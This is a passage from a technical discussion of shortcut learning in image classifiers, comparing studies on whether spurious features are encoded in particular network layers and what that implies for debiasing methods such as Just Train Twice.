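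The theory covers networks with only one hidden layer, so it can't predict the depth at which a shortcut forms, but it has consequences for methods that change the training data. Just Train Twice trains a network briefly, collects the examples it gets wrong, and gives them extra weight when training a second network. These errors are useful only if the first network already relies on the spurious feature, so that network must train at least until the early phase ends. Another method balances the groups by discarding matched examples. This raises λ and slows the early growth of w<sub>sp</sub>, which is proportional to ½ − λ. Raising λ from 0.05 to 0.25 reduces ½ − λ from 0.45 to 0.25.

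### Can a shortcut be traced to a single layer?

Boland and colleagues (2024) claim that one can isolate the layers where a shortcut's features appear, whereas Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that neither encoding nor forgetting is confined to a single layer. These conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measure different things.

According to the survey *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), Boland and colleagues trained one classifier on data with an artificial shortcut and another on data without it. The shortcuts were small red squares or semi-transparent curved lines that perfectly matched one class. They then tested both classifiers on the same images, in which the shortcut was equally common in both classes, and compared their average prediction depths. A difference in average prediction depth doesn't show which layers had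 to change for the shortcut to form. The survey notes that the method always needs a reference dataset without the shortcut and has not yet been tested on natural shortcuts, such as differences between hospitals.

Both groups find that the depth at which a model encodes a shortcut depends on the feature. Boland and colleagues saw this with noise and squares in their follow-up, and Tsoy and Konstantinov's encoding scores differ more between datasets than between architectures. For a given model and feature, most of the encoding can therefore occur within a narrow range of depths.

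The best evidence for a single location comes from ConvNeXt-T. Training only block 3 on clean data removed 76% of the added error on CIFAR-10 and 78% on Waterbirds, but only 10% on CelebA. This block is also probably the network's third stage, which contains half of its 18 convolutional units, so it is much larger than a single layer.

Tsoy and Konstantinov's claim that shortcuts are distributed is well supported as a general rule, but too strong if it means that no large part of a network can ever be decisive. Boland and colleagues' claim is plausible for the layers where a feature becomes visible, but correcting those layers might not remove the shortcut, since other blocks may learn to use the feature instead. A direct test would measure prediction depth and encoding in the same networks, then retrain only the layers that each method identifies.
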